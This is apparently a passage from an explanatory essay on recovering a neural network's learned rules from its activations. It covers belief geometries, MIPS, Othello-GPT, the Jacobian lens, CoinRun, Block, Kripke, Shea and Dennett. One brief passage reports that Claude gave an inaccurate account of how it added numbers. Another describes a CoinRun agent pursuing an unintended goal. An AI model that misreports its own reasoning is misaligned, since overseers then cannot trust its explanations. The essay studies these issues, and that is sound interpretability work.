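All these studies start with a known process and look for the shape it implies. Shai and colleagues suggested in 2024 that it should be possible to work backwards from the activations to the network's world model, but they didn't do it.

In principle, an observer could record where each symbol moves the activations and use this to estimate a table T⁽ˣ⁾ for each symbol. The movements are needed because the shape of the activations shows which beliefs occur but not which symbol leads from one to another. Even a perfect estimate would have the same limit as spectral learning, because a change of coordinates gives different tables with identical predictions. The tables would also describe the network's version of the process, which may be too simple. When Shai and colleagues added noise that linked their five processes, the networks still began by tracking them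 separately, which made their predictions less accurate. With stronger noise, the networks added dimensions later in training.

Levinson (2026) tried part of the reverse inference in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*. The method trains a sparse autoencoder, groups features that lie in the same low-dimensional region, and checks whether each group's activity fills a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. Levinson tested it on a transformer trained on five combined processes. It produced six groups, five of which each matched a different process, while the sixth was noise. The matching groups explained between 31% and 89% of the variation in the true beliefs, with an average of 61%. The search used no labels, but Levinson used the true beliefs to score the results and reported the best of many settings.

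Levinson then searched Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, and found 13 candidate shapes. If a shape represents a belief, a point's position in it should predict the next word better than any single feature does. Five candidates passed this test in at least one of its two versions, and none of three control groups made from random features did. For only one candidate, a triangle, did changing the model's activations also have a convincing effect. Two of its corners seemed to correspond to first-person and third-person writing, and pushing the activations from one towards the other often changed the text accordingly. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. Even a confirmed triangle would show only a set of states, not the rules for moving between them.

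### From activations to a program

For much simpler tasks than Othello, researchers have gone all the way from activations to rules. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, trained small recurrent networks on 62 tasks with lists of numbers, then used an automatic method called MIPS to turn each network into a Python program:

1. It searches for the smallest network that does the task perfectly in tests.
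2. It simplifies the weights without changing what the network computes.
3. It groups the hidden states and assigns each group a pattern of bits or a list of whole numbers.
4. It searches for short formulas that produce the next state and the output.

In a network that adds two binary numbers, about 10,000 recorded hidden states fell into four tight clusters, enough for two bits. MIPS tried all 24 ways of assigning bit patterns to the clusters and kept the shortest program. One bit was the output and the other the carry, so MIPS had recovered the schoolbook procedure. When hidden states encode whole numbers, MIPS looks for even spacing. Hidden values of 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 differ by multiples of 1.5, so the program can store them as 1, 2, 4 and 5.

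MIPS found a correct program for 32 of the 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's newest models, solved 30 from examples alone, but MIPS solved 13 that it didn't. In some tasks, related to the counting game, the network adds up its inputs and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number. MIPS solved these for divisors of two and three, but failed for every divisor from four to eight. Some failures occurred because noise put a few wrong entries in the table of states, and no short formula fits a table with errors. In others, the network stored a continuous quantity, so there were no separate states to find. The number of possible bit assignments to search also rises from 24 for two bits to about 2 × 10¹³ for four.

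An observer of Othello-GPT would need to write a much larger program and test it on new games, treating each disagreement with the network as a counterexample, as L* does. To check the network's version of the rules, the observer would also need new records of the real game.

Researchers can also test draft rules inside the network. Singh and colleagues fitted decision trees to sets of Othello-GPT's neurons, then replaced the neurons with the trees. The network still predicted legal moves accurately, whereas removing the same neurons sharply reduced its performance. But they built the trees from questions about the known board, and an observer who saw only sixty symbols would first have to discover that board.

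No published study appears to have recovered the complete rules of an unfamiliar game from a network's activations. Researchers have demonstrated the steps separately, mostly on small networks or with help from the known rules, but it remains a conjecture that the steps would work together for a game like Othello.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, mastered chess by playing against itself. Its designers gave it the rules, so what its network had to learn was which legal moves are good. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for chess concepts in the network that people might not already have. They represented each concept as a direction in the activations and collected positions that illustrated it.

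They then gave these positions to four top grandmasters. All four became better at solving positions of the same kinds after studying AlphaZero's choices. The concepts therefore passed from the network to people without anyone first putting them into words. With only four players, it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from practice. The experiment also depended on people who already understood chess very well, and a newcomer might have learned nothing from the same positions.

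### Asking the model for the rule

Language models can sometimes state a rule they have learned only from examples. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI models on input-output pairs from a function with a meaningless name. The models could then define the function, although no training example contained a definition. In another test, the training data gave only the distances from an unnamed city to known cities, and a model identified the unnamed city as Paris. The ability was unreliable, especially for smaller models and complicated rules.

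*Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), by Jan Betley, Xuchan Bao and colleagues, found something similar for a model's own habits. A model fine-tuned on examples of risky economic choices described itself as risk-seeking. These models already had words for everything they needed to report. Othello-GPT can output only its sixty symbols, so it can't answer questions about them. A more relevant experiment would be to fine-tune a language model on Othello games written in meaningless symbols and ask it for the rules.

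An observer can also read concepts from a language model's activations before the model produces any text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces a method called the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change to one layer's activations affects the words the model is likely to produce, at that point or later, and averages the effect over 1,000 texts. The lens can then turn a new set of activations into a ranked list of words that the model is ready to use. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer.

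The lens needs no labels because it uses the model's own vocabulary. In its basic form, it covers only concepts that correspond to a single item in that vocabulary, so on Othello-GPT it could list only squares. Its readings are also mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes another of Anthropic's methods, which produces explanations in ordinary language instead of single words.

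A fluent explanation can still be wrong, but there are several ways to check one:

- Turn the stated rule into a program and compare it with the model's answers, especially where a rival rule would give a different answer.
- Put the same question to a copy of the model that never saw the examples. If it gives the same answer, the answer may be a guess based on how the question is worded.
- Change the activations for the reported concept and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. The Jacobian lens allows this, because a researcher can swap the strengths of two words in the activations and leave everything else alone.

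The rule a model states can give the right answers and still misdescribe how the model gets them. Claude said it had added numbers by carrying the 1, which always gives the right sum, but it had used a different method.

### A processor with nothing hidden

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested neuroscience methods on a system that engineers already understood. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers and games consoles, while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record each of its roughly 3,500 transistors without error and switch off any of them.

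"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment in which researchers removed a simulated processor's transistors one at a time and checked whether each video game still started. Some removals stopped only one game, so a careless investigator might have concluded that there were "Donkey Kong transistors". But a transistor does a small job, such as helping to add two numbers, and one game may happen to depend on that job when the others don't. Other transistors' activity tracked the brightness of the latest point on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. The analyses found real patterns but didn't reveal how the processor works through its registers, adder and instruction cycle.

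A feature in a neural network can mislead an observer in the same ways. If switching it off makes one symbol impossible, the network needs the feature to produce that symbol, but the feature may have a more general function. The comparison isn't exact, because a games console keeps the rules of Donkey Kong in the game's program, and the same processor can run a different game without changing its transistors. Othello-GPT has no separate program, so whatever it has learned about the rules must be in its weights.

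## What it takes to have learned a rule

An investigator who could read everything in Othello-GPT's weights would still have to decide whether the model had learned the rules of Othello. People apply different standards. The least demanding requires correct behaviour on inputs like those in the training data, and a stricter one requires it on every possible input. Other standards require that the system can use what it learned on new tasks, or that it contains a structure that matches the domain and uses it to produce its answers.

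These standards can give different verdicts on three kinds of system:

- a lookup table, which stores a separate answer for each input
- a set of local heuristics, such as Othello-GPT's detectors for particular squares and lines
- a faithful map that the system sometimes misreads, such as the street map in the taxi model trained on random walks

### Success in training

All three systems can perform almost perfectly on familiar inputs, so success in training doesn't distinguish them. It also may not show what aim an agent has learned. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and collects a coin. The agent earned a reward only for collecting the coin, which in training was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin somewhere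 else, the agent often missed it and ran to the end of the level.

"Get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" had required the same moves on every training level, so the rewards couldn't favour one over the other. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but acts as if it had a goal that its designers didn't intend. "Goal" here describes only the agent's behaviour, which may come from nothing more than a habit of moving right.

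The failure became rarer as the coin's position varied more in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level also collected coins in the rest of it. A coin a few steps from the wall is evidence against "reach the end", just as a single game with three a's is evidence against "stop only after no a".

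*CoinRun* (2023) reports a different remedy. While its agent, ACE, was earning rewards, it saw the coin only at the right-hand end. It then kept learning in the test levels without rewards, and it went for the coin. Unrewarded levels can show that reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end sometimes call for different moves, but not which aim is right, so something else in the method must have favoured the coin.

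### A table with every answer

Correct behaviour on every possible input would settle which aim or rule fits. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued that even this isn't enough. His target was the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything a person might type. The argument has six steps:

1. English has finitely many words, and people can type only so many sentences in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite.
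2. A large enough team could therefore, in principle, list every conversation in which one party always replies sensibly.
3. A simple machine could search the list for a conversation that begins with everything typed so far, and type the next sentence in it.
4. The machine would then reply sensibly to whatever anybody typed during the hour.
5. The machine isn't intelligent, because its programmers thought of every reply.
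6. So the capacity to reply sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, which also depends on how a system produces its replies.

The argument depends mostly on step 5. Block supports it with a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The moves are brilliant, but they aren't evidence of the player's intelligence. Block allows that Martians whose minds worked quite differently from people's could still be intelligent, as long as they weren't machines of this sort. The argument also applies to rules. If somebody fills in a table of the counting game, that person has done the counting, and the table only contains the results.

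Block's machine would be too large to build. He roughly estimates that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, so the list would have 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies to this objection that the machine needs to be possible only in principle, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If being intelligent simply meant being able to reply sensibly, an unintelligent machine with that ability would be a contradiction in terms, however much storage it needed.

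A defender of the behavioural view could also require the system to avoid methods whose resource needs grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block answers that this concedes his point, since the new condition is about what happens inside the system.

Block's reply seems right about the concept, but the objection matters for anyone who tests real networks. A table of the counting game for every sequence of up to 100 moves would have about 2.5 × 10³⁰ entries, far more than any network can store. A network that answers correctly on random samples from that range must therefore use a more compact method than a complete table. The realistic worry is that it combines a smaller table with tricks. Block suggests that such a hybrid might converse as well as most people.

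### Plus and "quus"

Every physical system eventually runs out of memory or time, so none answers every possible input correctly. The claim that a network has learned to count in threes therefore covers more inputs than the network will ever process. In a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke asked what fact could make such a claim true of a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out his argument and the replies to it.

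Suppose a person has never added numbers as large as 57. Somebody asks them for 68 + 57, and they answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they have always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, they should have answered 5 to be consistent with what they meant before. Every sum they had done before fits both functions. If they reply that they learned a general rule for adding, the sceptic can reinterpret the words of that rule in the same way.

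Goodman's puzzle about "grue" concerns which generalisation the evidence supports. Kripke's sceptic grants that a person knows every fact about their own mind and past behaviour, and asks which of those facts makes it true that they meant addition by "plus". If none does, nobody ever means one thing rather than another, a conclusion Kripke called "insane and intolerable".

The dispositional reply is that a person means plus if they are disposed to give the sum when asked for it. This looks promising for a trained network, because its weights determine its response to every input it can receive, including those nobody has tried. An investigator who suspects a late exception, such as the one at the hundredth a, can run the network on that input.

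Very large numbers are a problem for this reply. Some numbers are so large that nobody could live long enough to add them, so a person's dispositions don't distinguish plus from a function that differs from it only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn answers that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though it would decay before it got there. Paul Boghossian objects that the glass could be there without changing its nature, whereas to add such numbers the person would need something like a brain the size of the universe. A person with that brain could also beat the world chess champion, but nobody thinks they have that ability now.

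Mistakes cause more trouble for the view that people mean whatever function matches their dispositions. Suppose a person always forgets to carry, and answers 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that they mean plus and got the sum wrong, but on this view they mean some other function and got it right. To fix this, Jared Warren counts only what people do in normal situations, when they are clear-headed and nothing interferes with their thinking. The encyclopedia's objection is that a clear-headed person might mean some quus-like function and keep giving ordinary sums by mistake. It's hard to see how a definition of "normal" could exclude this person without assuming what they mean.

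Networks raise the same difficulty. Suppose a chess network plays an illegal move once in several thousand turns. It may have learned the rules of chess and made a mistake, or it may have learned slightly different rules and followed them exactly. We can't determine which from the rules of chess or from the network's outputs, which would be the same in both cases.

David Lewis answered that some rules are more natural than others. Adding works the same way whatever the numbers, while quadding changes at 57, so addition is the better candidate for what the person meant. Boghossian sees no notion of naturalness that would cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. A practical objection is that people seem to know what they mean without comparing hypotheses for naturalness.

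### A structure that the system uses

Calling a network's error a slip would make more sense if the network contained a correct version of the rule and an investigator could find the fault in how the network used it. The philosopher Nicholas Shea has proposed conditions for saying that an internal structure represents something in the world.

One condition is a structural correspondence, which pairs parts of the system with parts of the world so that the relations within each match. Correspondences are easy to find. A traffic light in the street that changes from red to green to amber and back to red corresponds to the three states of the counting game, though it has nothing to do with the game. But if the player puts a light on the table, changes it with every a, and stops only on red, the light becomes part of how the player follows the rule. Shea therefore also requires exploitation, which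 means that the system's processing must respond to the relations between the internal parts, and the correspondence must help to explain why the system succeeds at its task.

His example is the map in a rat's brain. Some cells fire when the rat is in particular places, and cells for neighbouring places tend to activate each other. Before it moves, a rat can run through several sequences of these cells and take the route with the quickest sequence. This works because cells that activate each other stand for nearby places. A signal that merely gets stronger as some quantity grows doesn't qualify, because nothing depends on the relation between one signal and another.

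Beckmann and colleagues argue that the taxi model's map meets both conditions, and cite their edits to the taxi's position as evidence of exploitation. Those edits show that the model uses each intersection's pattern as a sign of the taxi's position, which is less than Shea requires. Another of their experiments comes closer. Erasing the model's record of earlier positions made the current position harder to read from the activations, but erasing the earlier moves had no such effect. The model therefore seems to compute the current position from earlier ones, which requires the connections between intersections.

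| Standard | Lookup table | Local heuristics | Faithful map, sometimes misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on familiar inputs | yes, if the table covers them | nearly always | nearly always |
| Correct on every input | only if the table is complete | only if the heuristics leave no gaps | no |
| Useful for new tasks | hardly | where the same clues still matter | yes, while the system reads the map correctly |
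| Matching structure that the system uses | no | for parts of the domain | yes |

A change to the counting game illustrates the third row. If the player could now stop only at remainder 1, a network with a three-state ring would have to change which state permits stopping, while a table would need new answers in about two thirds of its entries.

Othello-GPT is a mixed case in the last row. It has a structure that matches the board, but apparently none that matches the general rule about trapping discs.

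A complete table and a misread map get opposite verdicts in the second and last rows, so reaching a single answer requires deciding whether outputs or structure matter more. Shea's conditions aren't an agreed test either. Artiga (2026) argues that it's unclear whether structural representation, on any interpretation, can fill the role it has in recent theories.

### Patterns in behaviour

Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) defends judging a system by the patterns in its behaviour. On his account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item. A picture made of 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits to list dot by dot. If the dots form regular bars with a few exceptions, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits.

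Dennett applies this to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. In principle, somebody could arrange trillions of these cells into a computer that plays chess. One observer might predict the grid by calculating every cell at every step. Another, who realised that it was playing chess, could predict a great deal just by working out White's best move. Dennett concludes that the chess is really there, although the rule for the cells includes nothing about chess. The system also needn't contain a statement of the rules it follows, any more than a bird's wing contains the principles of aerodynamics.

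By this standard, a network has learned the counting game if "it stops only at multiples of three" is a far shorter way to predict its behaviour than a list of what it does, with its mistakes treated as noise. Errors are then much less of an objection, because a pattern can be real without being perfect. A network that uses a set of heuristics or a complete lookup table can also pass this test.

Dennett holds that two observers may find different patterns in the same behaviour, disagree about which parts are noise, and make different predictions in important cases, yet both predict well over the long run. He accepts the uncomfortable consequence that there may be no deeper fact about which of them is right. So there may be no answer to whether the chess network made a mistake or followed slightly different rules.

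Knowing the mechanism matters most when the noise has a cause. In the taxi model, that cause is often a weak position signal, and someone who knows this can predict which rides are likely to fail and prevent some of the failures. Dennett grants that predictions from lower-level details override those from higher-level patterns, and objects only that they usually take far too much work to make.

He could also add the weak signal's effects to his description of the behaviour and call that a better pattern. The two views would then disagree only about systems that behave identically on every input, such as a complete table and a counter, where there are no failures left to predict. Block's argument still gives a reason to say that only the counter has learned the rule, which a purely behavioural standard does not.

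### Two ways to add

Even if mechanism matters, looking inside a network may not settle what it has learned, as in the case of networks that do modular addition. In addition modulo 11, for example, 8 + 7 gives 4. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two algorithms that networks learn for this sort of task. Both place each number a on a circle at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w sets the angle between one number and the next.

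The Clock algorithm multiplies the coordinates of the two points to find the point at angle w(a + b), as if it were turning a clock hand by a steps and then by b. The Pizza algorithm takes the average of the two points, which lies inside the circle at half that angle, and then doubles the angle. It needs only absolute values, which are easier than multiplication for the usual layers of a network. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the Pizza algorithm's score for each possible answer c:

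|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The Clock algorithm's score lacks the first factor. Both scores are highest at the right answer, but this factor weakens the Pizza algorithm's signal when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their average is then close to the centre. Networks avoid most of this weakening by using several circles with different values of w. The table gives the score of the right answer on two circles, one where consecutive numbers are one eleventh of a turn apart and one where they are two elevenths apart.

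| Sum modulo 11 | Clock, either circle | Pizza, one eleventh | Pizza, two elevenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 + 7 = 4 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 8 + 3 = 0 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.96 |

An observer who sees only the answers can't tell the two algorithms apart, but the scores may reveal the difference, because a Pizza network scores the right answer higher for some pairs than for others. The difference is therefore partly one of behaviour if the scores count as output.

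The difference between the two algorithms may also disappear in a coarser description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which determines a number from its remainders after several divisions. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each cluster of neurons supports a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and the clusters' combined contributions single out one answer. So one investigator could correctly report that a pair of networks uses two different algorithms, and another could correctly report that both use the same one.

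### Several explanations for one network

Even at a fixed level of detail, more than one explanation may fit a network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

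One common strategy for explaining a network is to find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the outputs by itself, and then work out what its neurons mean. In a test on XOR, many different circuits reproduced the function perfectly, and each had several interpretations consistent with its activations.

The second strategy is to start with an algorithm and search for neurons that act as its intermediate steps. To test a match, the investigator changes a step in the algorithm and makes the corresponding change in the network. Both should then give the same output. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on the XOR network, and each passed perfectly in more than one place.

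An explanation can easily fit a network with four possible inputs by coincidence. A larger task allows many more interventions, which should eliminate many wrong explanations, but it also has far more candidate explanations than anyone can check. The result means that a perfect score on an intervention test can't by itself rule out an incompatible explanation that would score just as well, though it doesn't overturn the explanations of Othello-GPT or the taxi model.

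Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation has to be unique. Any explanation that lets someone predict or control a network may be enough for that purpose, but finding out which algorithm the network really uses takes stricter criteria, or several kinds of evidence that agree. The competing explanations in this experiment all describe ways to compute XOR, so they differ on how the network computes the function, not on whether it has learned it. An investigator can check whether it has learned XOR directly, because there are only four inputs. When a rule has endlessly many inputs, rival explanations may also differ on what the network will do with untested ones.
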